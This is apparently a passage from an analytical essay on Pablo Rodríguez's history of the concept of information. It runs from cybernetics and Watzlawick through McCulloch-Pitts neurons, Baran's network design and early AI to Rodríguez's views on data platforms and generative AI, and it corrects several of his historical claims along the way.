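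The general point is persuasive, since people must agree where a thing begins and ends before they can buy and sell it. But the patent record fits it badly. Process patents came early, and Stanford University received the basic patent on recombinant DNA methods in 1980. Patents on genes relied on the argument that an isolated stretch of DNA is a new chemical compound. When the US Supreme Court rejected patents on isolated natural DNA in 2013, in a case about two genes linked to breast cancer, it noted that the company's claims concerned the genetic information and not the chemistry. Describing genes as information therefore hurt the patent holder's case. Rodríguez wrote his essay three years before the ruling, but he repeated the argument eight years after it.

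### Everything as communication

In 1968 French television broadcast a debate in which the geneticist Jacob discussed codes and languages with the linguist Roman Jakobson and the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. Rodríguez notes that by then linguists had taken up theories of communication from information theory, and geneticists and immunologists had taken the terms "code" and "expression" from the study of language.

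Lévi-Strauss had the largest ambitions for the exchange. In *El signo de la "sociedad de la información"*, Rodríguez recounts that Lévi-Strauss treated kinship rules, trade and language as levels of one phenomenon, communication, and hoped that anthropology, economics and linguistics would one day merge into a single science of it. Wiener doubted that social life yields the kind of statistical series his methods required, and Lévi-Strauss answered with the example of phonology, the study of the sound systems of languages. His answer was fair for phonology, because speakers produce the same few dozen sounds millions of times, but a society has few marriages, and even fewer wars, to count.

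Gregory Bateson, the anthropologist from the Macy conferences, took cybernetics into psychiatry, and the psychologist Paul Watzlawick continued the work with a group in Palo Alto, California. Watzlawick illustrates their starting point with a man who kicks a dog and is bitten. The kick gives the dog information, but the energy for the bite comes from the dog's own metabolism. The group therefore stopped looking for drives inside a person and studied what people do to each other in a given situation. Bateson held that there is no communication without context, whereas Shannon's measure of information works only because it leaves context out.

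In 1967, Watzlawick and his co-authors concluded that one cannot not communicate. Behaviour has no opposite, since a person who does nothing is still behaving, and in the presence of others all behaviour acts as a message. An airline passenger who sits with closed eyes is telling his neighbours to leave him alone, and they usually understand.

Shannon's theory gives the axiom some support, because silence can be one of the possible messages and can carry information if the receiver expected something else. But the passenger may be asleep, and the neighbour would still learn something. The axiom doesn't distinguish between telling people something and letting them find it out. Janet Beavin Bavelas, one of the co-authors, conceded in 1990 that not all behaviour is communication. Rodríguez, by contrast, told Osorio and Polo that Watzlawick had stated an enormous truth about the present age.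 He means that once people regard every act as communication, someone can try to record and encode every act. This claim about institutions can be true even if the psychology is wrong.

### The information society

Economists and sociologists gave "information" another meaning. In 1962 the economist Fritz Machlup estimated that the production of knowledge made up 29 per cent of the US national product, counting schools, printing, broadcasting and much else. Alain Touraine in France and Daniel Bell in the United States then described a "post-industrial" society in which knowledge would matter more than factories. Machlup measured information in dollars, and his figure has no connection with bits or with Wiener's degree of organisation. It includes spending on schools regardless of what they teach.

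Rodríguez nevertheless connects the information society to cybernetics. In *El signo* he argues that people first had to understand communication differently, and rejects the idea that new machines simply acted on a passive society. The Costa Rican communication scholar Ignacio Siles González (2007) reaches a similar view in *Cibernética y sociedad de la información*, pointing out that Wiener had proposed a society organised around exchanges of information more than fifty years before, and more consistently than its later promoters. Siles González grants that the two projects are not identical. One large difference is that Wiener thought information made a poor commodity because it loses value as it ages and spreads, while the later promoters expected whole economies to depend on selling it.

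Governments took up the idea in the 1970s. A Japanese institute published a plan for an information society in 1972, and in 1978 Simon Nora and Alain Minc advised the French president on how to computerise the country. Rodríguez told Osorio and Polo that such programmes in some way anticipated the deregulation of telecommunications in the 1990s. This is hard to see in France, where Nora and Minc wanted a stronger state that could stand up to IBM, and a public monopoly went on to build the Minitel network. The claim better fits the United States, where courts and regulators were already opening the telephone business to competition.

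### What is virtual about a virtual community?

The 2012 subtitle ends with virtual communities, a term that the American writer Howard Rheingold popularized in a 1993 book about the WELL, an online forum near San Francisco. In the 2010 essay, Rodríguez discusses the internet through what he calls the metaphor of immateriality, the idea that information exists apart from any particular machine. He says this metaphor helped persuade the Pentagon to invest in a computer network in the 1960s, after von Neumann had argued that such a network could survive a Soviet attack. But von Neumann died in 1957, and the engineer Paul Baran made that argument in the early 1960s. The Pentagon agency that paid for the first network mainly wanted researchers to share expensive computers.

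The essay is better on the word "virtual". Rodríguez objects that it always implies a "real" counterpart, so people picture the internet as a copy of the world. His example is the classroom, which passes on knowledge by requiring people to gather in one place at one time. An online course drops that requirement, so it is another way of teaching rather than a copy of a classroom. He asks why so many commentators saw online communities as the end of social ties when people were building ties there, in another time and space. He adds that people had always sent and received signs, but only within the reach of their bodies.

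Rheingold's stories support his view. He once found a tick on his small daughter's head, and before the doctor's office called back, someone on the WELL had told him how to remove it.

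## What does the account say about computing and AI, and how was it received?

In his 2010 essay, Rodríguez calls the computer the star of the new mixture of social, biological and technical knowledge. He says its makers conceived it as an experiment to demonstrate that the brain is an "information processor". This reverses the order for most early computers. Two researchers described the brain as a logic circuit while the first electronic computers were still being built, and a computer designer then borrowed their description.

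### The computer as a model of the brain

The two researchers were Warren McCulloch, who later chaired the Macy conferences, and Walter Pitts, a self-taught logician of about twenty. In "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" (1943), they reduced the nerve cell to a switch. In their model, time runs in equal steps, and some of a cell's inputs excite it while others inhibit it. The cell fires at the next step if enough exciting inputs are active to reach its threshold and no inhibiting input is active.

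Cells like these can do logic. A cell with two exciting inputs, A and B, and a threshold of 2 fires only when A and B are both active. If the threshold is 1, either input is enough. Three cells can detect when exactly one input is active, just as a staircase light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up. A excites the first cell and B inhibits it, so it fires only when A is active and B is not. B excites the second cell and A inhibits it. Both cells excite a third, whose threshold is 1. If only A is active, the first cell fires and then the third. If A and B are both active, each blocks the other's cell and the third stays silent.

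McCulloch and Pitts argued that a loop of cells can keep firing after a stimulus has ended, which gives the network a memory, and that a network with a tape attached can compute whatever a Turing machine can. They cite only three works, including Hilbert and Ackermann's logic textbook, so Hilbert's influence is much easier to see in their paper than in Shannon's.

In June 1945 John von Neumann used the model in his draft design for the EDVAC, a computer funded by the US Army, which wanted artillery tables. He compared the computer's memory, control and arithmetic units to the neurons that connect other neurons, and its input and output devices to sensory and motor neurons. The idealised cells let him work out circuits for adding and multiplying without settling the details of the vacuum tubes.

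Alan Turing fits Rodríguez's claim much better. While designing a computer near London after the war, he wrote to the psychiatrist Ross Ashby that he was more interested in modelling the action of the brain than in practical computing. But in a letter of November 1946, von Neumann explained to Norbert Wiener the limits of such models. Turing, McCulloch and Pitts had shown that some mechanism can perform any task that a person can describe exactly, so a machine that performs a task doesn't show that the brain does it in the same way.

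Rodríguez told Lorca that statistics came long before cybernetics, but that computing appeared in the same years. The Army showed its first electronic computer, the ENIAC, to the press in February 1946, a few weeks before the first Macy conference, where von Neumann spoke about computers. Nineteenth-century statistics and Hilbert's logic can fairly be called prehistory of the computer, but cybernetics developed alongside it.

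### Von Neumann, Baran and the bombs

Rodríguez credits von Neumann with the argument for a network that could survive bombing, and says the argument succeeded. The argument was Paul Baran's, and nobody got a network built with it.

Baran was at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He proposed linking each station to several neighbours and cutting messages into short blocks, which each station would pass along whichever links still worked. His simulations suggested that three or four times the minimum number of links would keep most of the surviving stations in touch after a heavy attack. The Air Force liked the plan, but in 1965 the job was due to go to another defence agency. Baran advised against going ahead because he thought that agency would botch it. The designers of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, took up his reports in 1967, when their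 project was already funded for a different purpose.

Von Neumann had worked on something close enough to explain the mix-up. In lectures in 1952 he asked how to build a reliable machine out of unreliable cells of the McCulloch and Pitts kind, and one of his answers was to copy each part and take a majority vote. Suppose a cell gives the wrong output once in a hundred times. If three copies fail independently and the voting device is perfect, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them fail:

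3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about three errors instead of a hundred in every ten thousand. Von Neumann called his problem the synthesis of "reliable organisms from unreliable components", and Baran titled a 1960 paper "Reliable Digital Communications Systems Using Unreliable Network Repeater Nodes".

Baran also told the writer Stewart Brand in 2001 that McCulloch had inspired him by describing how one part of the brain can take over the function of another that a surgeon has removed. Rodríguez names the wrong man, and the real story would have supported his account better, because it shows an idea about the brain passing through cybernetics into the design of computer networks.

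### Cybernetics and artificial intelligence

AI seems to have had little place in *Historia de la información*. It doesn't appear in Rodríguez's catalogue abstract or among the keywords. The way he taught the book also suggests this. In *Periodismo y Sociedad de la Información II*, the syllabus of a seminar for journalists at the University of Buenos Aires, Rodríguez (2020) assigned it for a unit on the Macy conferences, cybernetics and the birth of digital systems. Machine learning came three units later, with readings by other writers. The timing may partly explain AI's small place in the book, which came out the year a neural network won ImageNet, a photo recognition contest, by a margin that surprised the field. Few people outside computer science were following the subject yet.

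Neural networks do descend from the 1943 paper, but McCulloch and Pitts had to choose every connection and threshold themselves. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, which gives each input an adjustable weight. Whenever the output is wrong, a rule shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have made it right. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single layer of such weights cannot represent some simple patterns, of which the staircase light is the usual example. A network with a layer in between can represent it, but Rosenblatt's rule gives no way to work out how much each weight in that layer contributed to an error. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986, calculates this by working backwards from the output, which is a form of feedback in the cybernetic sense.

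John McCarthy used the term "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He later explained that he chose it partly to avoid association with cybernetics, because he thought the cyberneticists' focus on analogue feedback was misguided and wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him. The best-known program at the workshop was the Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, which proved theorems by applying rules to strings of symbols, much as Hilbert had imagined mathematicians doing. The break with cybernetics was never complete, though. The Dartmouth proposal listed "neuron nets" among its topics, and Claude Shannon was one of the four people who signed it.

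This history fits awkwardly with Rodríguez's claim that statistics and the theory of computability came together in the concept of information, because the two separated again in AI. Symbolic AI inherited the rules and strings of computability theory, neural networks came to depend on statistics, and the two camps competed for money and reputation for decades.

Today's language models give him better support. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word). Training adjusts its weights to reduce −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. This is Shannon's measure, used to score predictions. Shannon also made a crude text generator by hand in 1948. He opened a book at random, picked a word, read on elsewhere until he met the same word again, wrote down the word that followed it, and repeated the process with the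 new word. The result sounds like English for a few words at a time.

In his 2025 article on Foucault and Simondon, Rodríguez approached generative AI through Gilles Deleuze instead. In 1986 Deleuze wrote of machines "of the third type", cybernetic and informational, which break the old link between human beings and labour. Rodríguez takes him to mean that things endowed with information, from molecules to integrated circuits, can now represent the world without people, and he finds this highly topical in the age of generative AI. The idea suits a program that writes paragraphs better than it suited the office computers of 1986. But such a program gets its language from a vast amount of human writing, so "without people" needs considerable qualification, and Rodríguez supplies much of it himself in interviews about AI.

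### From platforms to AI

Rodríguez wrote about data before he wrote about AI. Rodríguez (2019), in *Capitalismo, archivo e información*, an essay on a book by the Chilean philosopher Andrés Tello, argued that capitalism could accumulate only things and bodies until half a century ago, and that it can now accumulate data because anything can become data. He insisted that people construct all these data, since somebody has to decide what to record and how.

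Rodríguez takes the example of Corbis, the picture company that Bill Gates founded in 1989, from Tello. A Chinese firm acquired the rights to its 65 million original photographs, another company controls access to them, and the undigitised ones are ageing in a vault 70 metres underground. Rodríguez concludes that digitising multiplies and fragments a thing instead of simply duplicating it. The vault also shows that somebody has to pay before a thing becomes data, so the claim that "anything at all" can become data seems a little optimistic. Rodríguez himself sets another limit when he says that a good class contains something a recording can't capture, though he adds that a teacher who wants to lecture like an automaton might as well do it online.

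He gave Lorca examples from ordinary life. People used to swap cassettes in Parque Rivadavia, a park in Buenos Aires, and meet in bars, and now they have Spotify and Tinder. Rodríguez responds to the claim that Tinder turns desire into a technical procedure by saying that people also make calculations when they meet in person, and that human beings designed the algorithms. He also finds George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* a poor guide to surveillance today, because no villain sits behind the screen and people hand over their data to find out which bus to take. He is disturbed, however, that the algorithms can produce results their designers did not foresee.

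His politics follow from this. He told Osorio and Polo that defending privacy is worthwhile but too liberal an answer, because the idea of privacy is in crisis. A state-owned Google wouldn't help much either, since it would keep Google's definition of data, which is older than the company. He wants people to argue about that definition first. This is the most practical use he finds for the episteme, but he doesn't offer another definition, and without one it is hard to know what a different platform would do.

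In an interview about AI that Pirrotta and colleagues published in December 2025, Rodríguez defines AI as the accelerated calculation of cultural patterns. For example, a streaming service that recommends films formalises people's existing habits and compares them with other people's habits faster than anyone could before. So he dislikes talk of the "impact" of AI, which implies that it arrived from outside, and dystopias in the style of *Black Mirror*, because they portray everyone as a victim.

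This seems right about recommendations, and it fits with what he told Lorca about unforeseen results. People can create a pattern without anyone noticing it, as happened with the nineteenth-century suicide figures. But the claim is too narrow as a definition of AI. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger at Go than any human by playing only against itself, without using records of human games.

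The account also understates what the platforms add. Rodríguez argues that online hatred comes first and that filter bubbles, which show people more of what they already like, only amplify it. But he also says that while his thirteen-year-old daughter was studying for the entrance exam to a prestigious school, Instagram began sending her videos about how school was useless and she should invest her money and go to the gym. If she had no such opinions before, something other than her own patterns led Instagram to send them.

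Rodríguez describes AI as a "transfer" of intelligence to machines that leaves people with slightly less of their own. "Transfer" is an odd word for a historian of information to use, because copying a pattern does not remove it from the original. People may lose skills they stop using, but that is a claim about habits, and he offers no evidence for it.

Rodríguez's main proposal is that social scientists should help design AI systems. He says mathematicians and computer scientists treat the work as technical, but the machines calculate society, so people who study society should have a say. He also argues that citizens should learn to program, and that academics who refuse to engage with AI are being conservative while calling it critique. His proposal depends on people learning to program, because knowing how a society works isn't enough to build a recommendation system. The precedent of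 the Macy conferences is discouraging, since Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead took part alongside the engineers without changing Shannon's theory.

### Readers and reviewers

No journal or newspaper appears to have reviewed *Historia de la información*. People read and teach from short surveys more often than they discuss them in print, so the lack of reviews is weak evidence of how many people read the book.

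The only course known to have used the book is the 2020 seminar, which Rodríguez taught himself. His assigning it is not evidence of its reputation, but it does suggest what he thought the book was useful for. His much longer *Las palabras en las cosas* had come out the year before, but he assigned the shorter book to second-year master's students in journalism. He wanted them to see that "information" means far more than it does in a newsroom. He paired the book with *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*, a polemic by the French collective Tiqqun that attacks cybernetics as a way of governing people.

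*Las palabras en las cosas* (2019) received much more attention. Ortiz Palacios, Ferrari and Heredia had all reviewed it by the end of 2020, and it prompted Lorca's interview in *Página/12*, which a Brazilian institute published in Portuguese the next day. Osorio and Polo, from Ecuador, discussed the book with Rodríguez and told him that his research was opening new ground for philosophy and the social sciences. The 2012 book didn't come up.
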